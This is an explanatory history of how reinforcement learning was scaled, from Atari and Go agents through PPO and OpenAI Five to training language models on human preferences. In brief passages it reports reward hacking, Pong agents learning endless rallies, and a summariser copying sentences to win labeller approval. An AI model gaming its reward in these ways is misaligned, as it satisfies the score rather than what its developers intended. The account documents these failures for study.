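# How reinforcement learning was scaled up in frontier language models: the results that led to it, from Atari to 2026

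## Reinforcement learning for language models, and what it means to scale it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, gets a score, and adjusts to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It first became famous through programs that played games. Around 2022, the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were using it as a short final stage of training. The computer scientist Yann LeCun had earlier joked that if intelligence is a cake, RL is the cherry on top, as Lambert recalls in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. By the end of 2025, RL was using much more computing power. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that it had "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining", in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Karpathy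 added that models had stayed about the same size while RL runs had become much longer.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives ordinary text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It can continue almost any document, but pretraining does not check whether the continuation is a valid proof or a program that runs, which is what RL scores.

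### One training step

Lambert uses the example question "What is the sum of all prime numbers below 20?" The model being trained receives this question as a prompt. RL researchers call the model the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and a language model already is one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action as the next token or, on a coarser view, the whole answer.

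Because the model draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, running it sixteen times on the same prompt gives sixteen different attempts. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Most will contain some working before the answer, known as a chain of thought. A short script extracts each final answer and compares it with 77. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, and the model is never shown how to add up primes. Suppose four of the sixteen match. The algorithm changes the parameters slightly to make those four rollouts more probable and the other twelve less so, then moves on to new prompts with the updated model.

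The rule behind the change is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a rollout, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that rollout. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. $R$ is the reward, and the baseline $b$ is roughly the expected reward. The advantage, $R-b$, determines whether to move along that direction or against it, and how far. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over rollouts from the policy itself, estimated in practice from as many as the available compute allows. The left side is the direction of steepest increase in $J$, the average reward.

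This formula never differentiates $R$, so any program can compute the reward, including one that just compares two numbers. It also applies the same advantage to every token of the rollout, so if a rollout reaches the correct answer after a page of digression, training reinforces the digression too.

Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. Suppose a policy with a single parameter picks answer A or answer B with equal probability, and A earns a reward of 11 while B earns 10. For the usual logistic policy, the direction term is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, a sample of A changes the parameter by +5.5 and a sample of B changes it by −5. The average change is +0.25, correctly towards A, but it takes many samples to detect among swings that large. With a baseline of 10.5, A gives 0.5 × 0.5 and B gives −0.5 × −0.5, so every sample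 changes the parameter by +0.25. In real cases some noise remains, but subtracting a constant baseline still leaves the average unchanged. Because probabilities add up to 1, the direction terms average to zero over the policy's own choices, and multiplying them by a constant still gives an average of zero.

Algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the baseline $b$. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the standard method for years, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) drops the critic and uses the average score of the rollouts on the same prompt. In the example that average is 0.25, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before any rescaling. Strictly, each rollout's baseline should exclude its own score. Lambert shows that excluding it makes the gradient estimate exactly unbiased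 and changes the estimate only by a constant factor.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the settings for its pure-RL run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts. To save time, the company generated 8,192 rollouts at once and split them across 16 updates. By the last of those updates, the policy was slightly different from the one that had generated the rollouts. Such rollouts are called off-policy data, and PPO's main safeguard, a limit on how far each update can move the policy, exists partly because of them.

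The explanation so far applies only if a higher reward means a better output. A reward is verifiable when it comes from a check, such as whether an answer matches 77 or whether code passes a suite of tests. Essays have no such check, so developers train a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. The task, tools, starting state and scoring together make up the environment. A policy can score well without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs.

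### A policy has to succeed sometimes

If all sixteen attempts at the primes had failed, or all had succeeded, every reward would have equaled the average, so every advantage would have been 0 and the step would have provided no training signal. For a policy that succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $N$ rollouts contains both outcomes is $1-p^N-(1-p)^N$. *CoScale-RL* (2026) multiplies this by $N$ to get the expected number of rollouts that provide a signal.

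Most rollouts are wasted when the success rate is very low. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 64 rollouts contains a success about 6% of the time, so on average only about 4 of every 64 rollouts contribute to training. At 1%, a group contains a success about 47% of the time. At 20%, the chance of no success is below one in a million.

Each attempt also yields less information when the model rarely succeeds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pretraining yields about 3 bits of information per token for most of the run. A right-or-wrong reward yields at most one bit, and only at the end of the rollout. At a 0.1% success rate, the outcome is so predictable that it yields about a hundredth of a bit. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that rollouts can run to hundreds of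 thousands of tokens, and that generating tokens one after another is much slower on current hardware than processing existing text. These figures explain why RL from a weak starting model looked hopeless to sensible people, but they don't measure how useful the information is. A bit about whether a proof works may be worth more than a bit about the next word in a news story.

Changing the algorithm may not help a model that never solves the problem it is trained on. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small model a path-finding puzzle that it never solved, on a star-shaped graph with ten arms of ten nodes. They tried plain RL and three methods meant to give credit for intermediate steps or to encourage variety. All four scored zero, though all four worked on a three-armed version that the model initially solved about 20% of the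 time. The model learned to solve the ten-armed version when five-armed graphs were added to the training data, with the algorithm unchanged. The choice of easier problem mattered, since training on two-armed graphs taught the model to try two arms and then commit, which doesn't work when there are ten.

Partial credit can also help a model start learning problems it never fully solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed on coding problems where the model never passed them all. After it switched back to rewarding only programs that passed every test, the share of such programs stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose to nearly 100%.

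*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct evidence on whether more training can make up for rare successes, though from tiny models in a toy puzzle world. It predicts whether a run will learn an action from the number of groups expected, before training, to contain at least one success from that action. Runs with about 35 such groups had even odds of learning it, those with 10 had one chance in ten, and those with 80 had nine in ten. When the training budget was made four to eight times larger, 15 of 20 runs learned a behaviour that none of 90 earlier runs had. If the threshold carried over to large models, which these experiments do not establish, a 0.1% success rate with groups of 64 would need about 36,000 rollouts for even odds, a practical number that amounts to some 70 steps at DeepSeek's batch size. A success rate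 of one in a million would need 35 million rollouts, several times as many as DeepSeek's whole run.

This is one reason why the timing of RL's success depended on base models. Lambert reports that, according to several sources, RL for reasoning became viable in about 2024, with the leading models of that time. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion-parameter and 16-billion-parameter models failed to improve scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while the same approach worked on models of 32 billion parameters and up. But a policy's size seems to matter less than what it can already do some of the time. DeepSeek also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for a conventionally tuned counterpart.

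### What can grow

RL compute means all the computation that goes into RL training, for generating rollouts and for updating the model. (Test-time compute is separate: it is what a finished model spends on answering.) Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the generating part as a product,

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems in each batch, $n$ the rollouts per problem and $M$ the number of update steps. DeepSeek's run comes to 32 × 16 × 10,400, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

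How compute is divided among these factors affects the result. In experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s, Cheng and colleagues found that the best number of rollouts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off. In one setting, groups of 2,048 did no better than groups of 512. Extra rollouts turn up rare correct answers on hard problems and make existing success more reliable on easy ones, but with a small budget it is better to spread the rollouts over more problems. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also found that smaller groups worked better for about the same total number of attempts. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 4 or 16, the model learned the new behaviour in 9 out of 10 runs, compared with only 1 out of 10 in groups of 256, because a second success in a group adds little to the first.

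The product leaves out three other things that can grow. The number of distinct tasks determines how long a run can continue before it is mostly repeating tasks. The length of a rollout matters because generating a 50,000-token answer takes at least a hundred times as much compute as generating a 500-token one, yet each counts as one rollout. The size of the model determines how much compute each token takes.

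An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. It is the natural unit here because gains from RL tend to come from multiplying compute rather than adding a fixed amount. *bits per sample*, an essay on the information RL provides, charts success rates in the same unit, assuming that going from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes as much compute as going from there to one in 1,000. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* reports that OpenAI staff said the company's o3 model used ten times the training compute of its predecessor, o1, an increase of one order of magnitude. Such an increase could come from running ten times as many steps, or from slightly more than doubling the number of problems, the rollouts per problem and the rollout length together, and the total alone doesn't show which.

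### The cycle, and how to check it

This report tests one explanation of why larger runs were funded, which is that progress followed a cycle. On this account, an experiment succeeded, or it stalled and researchers learned something from the failure. A dataset, often a collection of problems with checkable answers, made the next gain measurable. An algorithmic fix removed the obstacle that had held up the previous attempt, and the result justified a larger run, which eventually met another obstacle.

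Stated loosely, the claim is nearly impossible to refute, since most engineering can be described as trial, measurement, repair and a bigger trial. It is informative only if the steps happened in the claimed order and each led to the next. The dataset should have existed before the gain it measured. The fix should address a failure that somebody had already seen, and removing it should bring the failure back. The larger run should come after the result, and the people who funded it should have cited that result at the time.

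The cycle would be less convincing if laboratories had committed to large runs before any result justified them, or if celebrated fixes made no difference in later comparisons. Growing budgets are another possible explanation, because a company with ten times the chips will run bigger experiments of every kind. The strongest alternative explanation is that base models improved. If an old algorithm began to work because the base model now succeeded once in five attempts instead of once in a million, then the cycle describes what RL researchers worked on more than what caused the progress. A test would keep the RL method fixed and change the base model. DeepSeek's results are a rough version of that test, and they favour the base-model explanation, because RL failed with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters and then succeeded with larger ones.

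Some of these links are easier to check than others. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) points out that a published paper presents a result but mostly leaves out how it was reached, including the failed attempts. Experiment logs, code versions and publication dates can be used to check the order of events and the evidence, but not people's stated reasons, and people's accounts of their own past reasoning are unreliable. The weakest link is "the result justified a larger run", because it is a claim about why somebody spent money. For companies that publish little, the evidence on that point is mostly what participants recalled afterwards or what outsiders have inferred.

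## Learning to play games, 2013 to 2019

In December 2013 DeepMind, a London company, released a program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave a neural network only the pixels on the screen, the changes in the score, the list of possible actions and a signal when a game ended. The network beat all previous methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three.

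Researchers had reasons to doubt that this would work. In the early 1990s a program called TD-Gammon had reached a superhuman level at backgammon by playing against itself, but the same approach did worse at chess, Go and checkers. Many concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice made the program explore. Other work showed that combining neural networks with this kind of RL could make the estimates diverge, and most researchers switched to simpler linear models.

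### DQN and its two stabilisers

DeepMind's method, the deep Q-network or DQN, doesn't adjust action probabilities directly as a policy gradient does. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking that action and playing as well as possible afterwards, with distant rewards counting for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores with a random one. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

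$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, the agent scores one point by breaking a brick, and the network estimates a value of 5 for the best next action. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network had estimated 5 for the action that broke the brick, training raises that estimate towards 5.95.

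The target includes the network's own estimate, so an update that changes the estimates also changes the targets, and errors can compound. The training data are also a problem, because successive frames are nearly identical and the agent's current choice of actions determines what it sees next. If the agent mostly moves left, it trains mostly on scenes from the left of the screen, and a small change in the estimates can abruptly shift its training to scenes from the right.

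With experience replay, DQN stored the most recent million frames and trained on random batches of 32, which mixed old situations with new ones and used each several times. The other fix, a target network, is a second copy of the parameters, $\theta^-$ in the formula, which stays frozen between periodic refreshes so that the estimates have a fixed target to move towards. The 2013 algorithm had replay, and DeepMind added the target network in the 2015 version. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), both dramatically improved performance. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that switching replay off caused a severe deterioration.

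The 2015 version, published in *Nature*, used the same algorithm and settings for 49 games. DeepMind trained a separate network on each game for 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. It rescaled the scores so that random play was 0% and a professional human games tester was 100%, and reported performance comparable to the tester's across the 49 games.

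The scores behind that average varied widely between games. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) compared methods on 57 Atari games, starting the test games from positions that humans had reached. DQN's mean score was 121.9% but its median was only 47.5%, because very high scores on some games raised the mean.

### A shared set of games

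The collection of Atari games, called the Arcade Learning Environment, already existed when DeepMind started, and other researchers had tested linear methods on it. It did for RL roughly what a common exam does for schools. A new trick could now be compared with the last one on the same games and the same scale, as in this comparison from 2016:

| Method | Training | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
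| DQN | 8 days, one GPU | 121.9% | 47.5% |
| Gorila (DQN on many machines) | 4 days, 100 machines | 215.2% | 71.3% |
| Double DQN | 8 days, one GPU | 332.9% | 110.9% |
| Dueling Double DQN | 8 days, one GPU | 343.8% | 117.1% |
| Prioritised DQN | 8 days, one GPU | 463.6% | 127.6% |
| A3C with memory | 4 days, 16 CPU cores | 623.0% | 112.6% |

Gorila ran DQN on 100 machines but improved on it less than Double DQN did on a single GPU. Double DQN mainly corrected the target, which tended to be too high because DQN took the maximum of several noisy estimates. In this period, a better algorithm could therefore help more than using 100 times as many machines. The ranking in the table depends on the choice of summary, since A3C had the best mean and Prioritised DQN the best median.

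Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combined several of these improvements, reached a median of 100% after about 18 million frames, as Irpan (2018) notes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. The original DQN had not reached that level after 200 million.

### Many actors, one learner

Replay uses memory, and it only suits algorithms that can learn from an older policy's data. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) replaced it with parallel play. Sixteen copies of a game ran at once on a single machine, each with its own process choosing actions. The copies were in different situations, so their combined data were varied without a stored history. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, also credits this variety with stabilising training. Each process played a few steps, used a critic to estimate the advantages, and updated the shared parameters without waiting for the others.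 With 16 processes, A3C reached a reference score 12.5 times as fast as with one.

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, separated playing from learning. In A3C every worker both played and computed parameter changes, whereas IMPALA's actors only played and sent their recorded games to a central learner, which could process them in large batches on a GPU. With 500 CPUs and one GPU, the system handled 250,000 frames a second. On a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, it took around 10 hours to match the performance A3C had reached in seven and a half days.

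The learner kept updating while the actors played, so its training data was off-policy, meaning that older versions of the policy had played the games. IMPALA corrects for this with V-trace, which multiplies the update for each action by the learner's current probability for that action divided by the probability the actor gave it. This ratio was capped at 1 in these experiments because large weights make the updates noisy. If the actor gave an action a probability of 0.5 and the learner now gives it 0.1, the update is multiplied by 0.2. If the probability has instead risen from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio is 3, which the cap reduces to 1.

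On a laser-tag task, the system scored 31.3 with the V-trace correction and 5.0 without any correction. On a maze task the gap was small, 46.8 to 40.3. A simpler correction that reweighted only the policy's update did better than V-trace on two of the five tasks. Some correction helped, but its exact form mattered less until the data became much older.

### PPO's limit on each update

OpenAI published a different way of handling old data in 2017. Games are expensive to generate, so researchers would like to make several updates from each batch. But a policy gradient is only accurate for the policy that generated the data, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated steps often changed the policy destructively. An earlier method, TRPO, imposed a hard limit on how far the policy could move, at the cost of a more complicated optimisation.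 PPO puts a limit in the objective itself:

$$L = \text{mean}\big[\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

In this formula, $r$ is the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the games, not the reward. $A$ is the advantage. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the allowed range with the nearest end of that range. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

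Suppose that in some position the policy gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each. The batch contains one move left, with an advantage of +1, and one move right, with an advantage of −1. Both ratios start at 1, so $L$ is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. After a few small updates, the probability of left is 0.6 and the probability of right is 0.4. The ratios are now 1.2 and 0.8, so $L$ is (1.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.2.

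Another step might take left to 0.7 and right to 0.3, with ratios of 1.4 and 0.6. Without clipping, the objective would rise to 0.4, and training would keep raising left's probability until it was nearly 1, based on only two moves. With clipping, the two terms stay at 1.2 and −0.8, so the objective stays at 0.2 and these moves no longer change the policy. The policy then plays new games, and the ratios reset to 1. If left still looks better, its probability can now rise from 0.6 to 0.72.

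The minimum in the formula matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. Suppose training on other positions had lowered the probability of left to 0.3, giving ratios of 0.6 and 1.4. Clipping alone would fix the terms at 0.8 and −1.2, so training on them would not correct the policy. Taking the minimum gives 0.6 and −1.4 instead. These terms still change with the policy, so training raises the probability of left again.

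Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The version that clipped at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, worse than random, because of a very low score on one task. PPO learned fastest on 30 of 49 Atari games, but a rival method called ACER had the best final score on 28, against 19 for PPO. PPO was appealing mostly because it came close to or beat more complicated methods and required changing only a few lines of an ordinary policy-gradient program.

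### Go, chess and self-play

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games, then improved through RL. Its successor in 2017, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from random play. Later that year, AlphaZero also left out knowledge specific to Go, such as the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. It used the same algorithm to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. All three programs still had the exact rules, which they used to look ahead.

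The last two learned in a loop. A network suggests promising moves, and a tree search uses those suggestions to examine possible continuations. The search usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. The network is then trained to match the search's choices and to predict who will win, so the next search starts from a stronger network. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, calls this an amplification process. The trained network also let the search focus on fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it played.

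Self-play also avoids the problem of a policy that never succeeds. When a player faces a copy of itself, one of them normally wins, even if both play badly, so there is a training signal from the start. The opponent then improves at the same rate as the learner, which keeps the success rate near one half. Maths problems, by contrast, do not automatically come with easier versions for a weak learner to start on.

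### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five. Each team sees only part of the map, whereas Go players see the whole board, and a match lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which made around 20,000 decisions per match, compared with roughly 150 moves in a game of Go, and chose each time among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. It used PPO, the first algorithm OpenAI tried that showed any learning progress.

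OpenAI Five's training run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, with 180 days of actual training. By the time of its main matches, it had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computing, or about 7 × 10²² operations. Up to 1,536 GPUs updated the network, while separate machines ran the matches and others chose the actions. In 80% of matches the newest policy played itself, and in the rest it played older versions. OpenAI changed the network or the game environment about every two weeks, and used a set of techniques it called surgery to carry over the trained parameters instead of starting again.

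On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. It then played the public for four days and won 99.4% of 7,257 matches. Human players abandoned 3,140 of the matches it won, often because they were losing, but its win rate is still about 99% without those matches. The restrictions on play are a more important limitation. Matches used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out some items, and OpenAI Five relied on hand-written rules for buying equipment. OpenAI's staff also used their knowledge of the game to add rewards for things like collecting resources, which Berner and colleagues considered important for successful training.

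OpenAI had earlier built a bot for a much simpler one-against-one version of Dota 2. That success may have led OpenAI to pay for the larger run, but the project's record doesn't establish this. Berner and colleagues attribute the result to scaling existing methods. Compared with AlphaGo, they used batches 50 to 150 times larger, a model 20 times larger and 25 times as much training time.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II, was similar or slightly larger in scale. It started by imitating human play, then trained against a league of other agents. In October 2019, DeepMind reported that it ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

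### Trading training for thinking

These projects were too expensive to repeat at ten different sizes, so they couldn't show how performance depended on compute. Jones studied that question with Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The game is small enough that Jones could repeat the training hundreds of times and vary the difficulty by changing the board size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using around 500 GPU-hours in all.

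Performance rose smoothly with compute. Between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute raised an agent's rating by about 500 points on Elo, the rating system used in chess. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results from small boards predicted those from larger ones fairly well.

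Jones then varied how many positions an agent searched before each move, at the suggestion of Jared Kaplan, a physicist who had worked on scaling laws for language models. With ten times the training compute, an agent could play as well using about a fifteenth of the compute at test time, for example by searching 4 positions per move instead of 60. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute at test time than in training. He suggested that search can substitute for training because it only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

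Training uses compute once, while search uses it at every move. For an agent that will play very few games, a short training run and a long search may be more efficient.

This study covered one simple game, and its largest runs used about 10¹⁷ operations, several hundred thousand times fewer than OpenAI Five. Its exact numbers may not apply even to other board games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar rates of improvement with compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but a different rate in Jones's data for Hex, perhaps because the games differ or because the networks were enlarged in different ways.

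### Why many researchers remained unconvinced

Irpan, who worked on RL at Google Brain, wrote that when people asked whether RL could solve their problem, the right answer was no at least 70% of the time. Part of his complaint was how much experience RL needed. Rainbow needed 18 million frames, far fewer than DQN, but that was still 83 hours of play for games that most people pick up in minutes. In the many areas without a fast simulator, nobody could generate that much experience.

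The results were also unreliable. Irpan trained ten copies of a policy to balance a simulated pendulum, a very easy task. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and random choices, yet three of the ten failed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, which Irpan summarises, Peter Henderson and colleagues found that multiplying the reward by a constant could significantly change performance, and that two implementations of the same algorithm could get different scores with identical settings. Even with five runs per method, a common standard, an apparently clear difference could be due to chance. This casts some doubt on the comparisons behind the celebrated fixes too. PPO's ablation used three seeds per task, although luck is less likely to explain the gap between 0.82 and −0.39 than the gap between 0.82 and its best rival's 0.74.

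Skills also rarely transferred. A DQN agent that had mastered one Atari game had learned nothing useful for the next, and researchers tested it on the game it had trained on. Irpan describes an experiment in which pairs of agents learned to play laser tag against each other. When researchers matched players from different pairs, both played badly, even though the pairs' training had differed only in the random seed. IMPALA had made some progress on transfer. An agent trained jointly on its 30 three-dimensional tasks averaged 46.5%, compared with 44.5% for separate specialists. On Atari, though, one agent trained on all 57 games had a median score of 59.7% and a mean of 176.9%, while specialists with the same network had a mean of 957.6%.

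*Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw*, an article in The Gradient, argued that the flaw was the usual practice of training agents from scratch. It compared this to learning a board game from a friend who lists the legal moves but won't explain the aim.

In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a platform with more than 1,000 environments, including games and websites, in which an agent saw the screen as pixels and acted through a keyboard and mouse. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, expected fundamental advances from it. In *Issue 19* of the newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2016) took OpenAI's effort as a sign that competition in AI was moving to "environments and computation, rather than static datasets".

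By early 2018 Irpan had heard that Universe was too difficult and that little had come of it. This account is second-hand, but research on web tasks is consistent with it. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform where agents perform web tasks with low-level mouse and keyboard actions. The Decoder quotes the paper's conclusion that the gap between agents and humans "remains large".

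Here OpenAI had the environments and a working algorithm, but they were not enough, probably because an untrained agent clicking on pixels almost never books a flight by accident and so gets almost no reward to learn from. It also has no equally bad opponent to beat, as a Go program does when it plays itself. If that is right, the agent lacked prior knowledge of words, buttons and what people want from a website. This would favour the explanation that RL later succeeded because base models were better.

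Two years later, Tessler replied to Irpan in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had dealt with most of these problems, including the need for so much data. Irpan's essay had already listed several possible solutions, including using RL only for fine-tuning, after a faster method had given the policy a reasonable start, as in the first AlphaGo.

### What language-model researchers inherited

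Of the methods from this period, PPO influenced language models most directly. OpenAI later used it to train them on human preferences, and GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, keeps PPO's clipped ratio. Replay and Q-learning, the main components of DQN, had much less influence. Language models already assign a probability to every action, so they are well suited to policy gradients.

A typical large RL run for a language model also divides the work as IMPALA and OpenAI Five did. One group of processors generates rollouts, while another updates the parameters and sends them back to the first group. Rollouts can therefore still come from out-of-date parameters, and the probability ratios in V-trace and PPO are still the basic tools for dealing with this.

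Many of the same people moved to work on language models. Alec Radford, a co-author of the PPO paper, was the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT models. Berner and colleagues credit Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with research direction on the Dota project, and Pachocki later became OpenAI's chief scientist. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also reused a name from the failed attempt to train computer users, giving the computer-use part of its ChatGPT agent the codename "World of Bits 2".

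These researchers also brought a belief that RL keeps improving with more compute. OpenAI Five was the most expensive evidence for this, and Jones's curves were the most careful. But both came from games that took little compute to simulate, had a clear winner and always provided an opponent of the right strength. Language tasks had few of these advantages. The original AlphaGo was the more useful precedent for them. It had learned from human examples before it learned from winning, although AlphaGo Zero had shown that the human examples were unnecessary in Go.

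## Learning from human preferences, 2017 to 2023

Games have built-in scores, but no program can reliably score how good a summary is or how tactful an email is. People can, but an agent that trains for thousands of hours needs far more scores than people have time to give.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward model on human choices. A person watched pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better clip in each pair. The reward model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the reward for ordinary RL. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

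On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained with RL on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, agents matched or beat ordinary RL on some of the seven Atari games tested, but the one playing Q*bert never got past the first level. Most strikingly, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no score, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

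The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they played endless rallies. The need for continued comparisons already made human time a significant cost. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labels for one Atari run cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing $25.

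### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. To turn comparisons into scores, a reward model $r$ gives each answer a number, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability, much as the Elo system does with players' ratings. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 2 and the rejected answer 0. It then assigns an 88% probability to the person's choice, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 2.13, and training would raise the preferred answer's score and lower the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, not on their individual values.

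Even a weak policy can learn from such a reward from the first step, because some of its mediocre summaries will be better than others. On a maths problem, sixteen attempts may all be wrong and earn the same 0, which gives the policy nothing to learn from. This is probably part of why RL from preferences worked on language models years before RL on hard reasoning problems did.

### Summaries, and a penalty for drifting

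*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, using PPO. Each main run used two million rollouts, more than a third of the number in DeepSeek's much later run. But the rollouts were only 24 tokens long for story continuations and at most 75 for summaries.

A reward model is only reliable on the kind of text it was trained on. As the policy changes, its answers become less like that text, and the scores mean less. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

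$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become eight times as likely as the starting model to write a particular summary, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.1 × log 8, or about 0.21, from that summary's reward. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. It also discourages the policy from giving the same answer every time and keeps the text coherent.

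A bug showed how well the last part worked. A code change reversed the reward but still pushed the model towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write it, even from innocent openings. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only after it had finished.

Training a model to continue stories took only 5,000 human comparisons, each a choice of the best of four texts. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Training a model to summarise took 60,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, which was suspiciously high. The model was copying whole sentences from the posts, and labellers slightly preferred a post's first three sentences to the model's summary. Their instructions told them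 to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the accuracy of a copied sentence is quick to check.

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of the labels. They had collected labels continuously during training, which left little time to catch careless work, and they planned to switch to large batches. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues made that switch in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labellers agreed with the researchers, which was 77% of the time. The dataset had 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the feedback did better still,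 and people preferred its summaries about 65% of the time even after a correction for their greater length.

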